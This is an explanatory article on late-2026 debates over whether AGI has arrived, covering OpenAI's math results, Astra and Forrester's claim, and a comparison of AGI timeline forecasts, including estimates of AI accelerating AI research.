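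In October OpenAI published a large set of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, allowed that the system might be a real step towards AGI, but wrote that it might also be a clever use of proof-checking software and generated training data that doesn't extend beyond mathematics. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had not explained its procedure or said how often the model failed.

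Other experts apply stricter or looser standards. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, an objection close to Chollet's. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, had been using Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The consultancy Forrester accepted the claim. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies a four-stage definition that the company had published 13 months earlier and places Astra at the first stage.

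Forrester at least wrote down its standard in advance. The claim was premature by the work-based standard in OpenAI's own charter, because Astra failed most of the routine office tasks on AutomationBench. The claim is stronger under definitions based on breadth, and stronger still if AGI means only the ability to attempt anything someone can describe in words, but GPT-4 also met that last standard.

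### Forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts range from next year to mid-century, and they predict different things. The table also draws on *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", without a definition | 2027 |
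| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI research staff better than the best human one | 2027 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, including the SAT criterion | June 2028 (middle half of forecasts: November 2026 to March 2032) |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | "General" AI, including robotics | February 2033 (middle half: March 2029 to June 2041) |
| LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 (median) |

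Only the Metaculus questions use exams as criteria. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own predictions. It counted two of last year's ten as correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Lee points out that nobody will be able to grade "AGI 2027" this way, because the report doesn't define it.

Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the spread in forecasts. The LEAP panel's median is 17 years later than that of the stricter Metaculus question, even though only the Metaculus question requires a robot. The panel therefore seems to expect slower progress, or to doubt that AI will do the last few kinds of task well and cheaply. Its members answered before Astra came out, and superforecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress, so the panel's median of 2050 is probably too late, though an 18-month track record gives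 little basis for correcting a forecast that covers 24 years.

The forecasts with the earliest dates now rest mainly on AI's contribution to AI research. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and could start a runaway loop. Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, work that would once have taken five years takes about three, and less if the acceleration keeps growing.

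Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters predict when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, the whole group thought it likely in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

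This is much better evidence about timing than an exam score, because it concerns the speed of progress and a mechanism that could increase it, but it is still uncertain. The estimate covers only Anthropic, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up there were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. The forecast moved this far in three months, so it could also move back.

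Under some definitions, automating AI research would not produce AGI immediately. Automated researchers would still need computing power for experiments, and a company can't build data centres as fast as it can copy a model. They would also have to solve problems whose solutions are harder to check than code, such as how a model can keep learning on the job or how a robot can work safely in an unfamiliar kitchen. Aschenbrenner allowed that robotics might take longer, but thought that millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.
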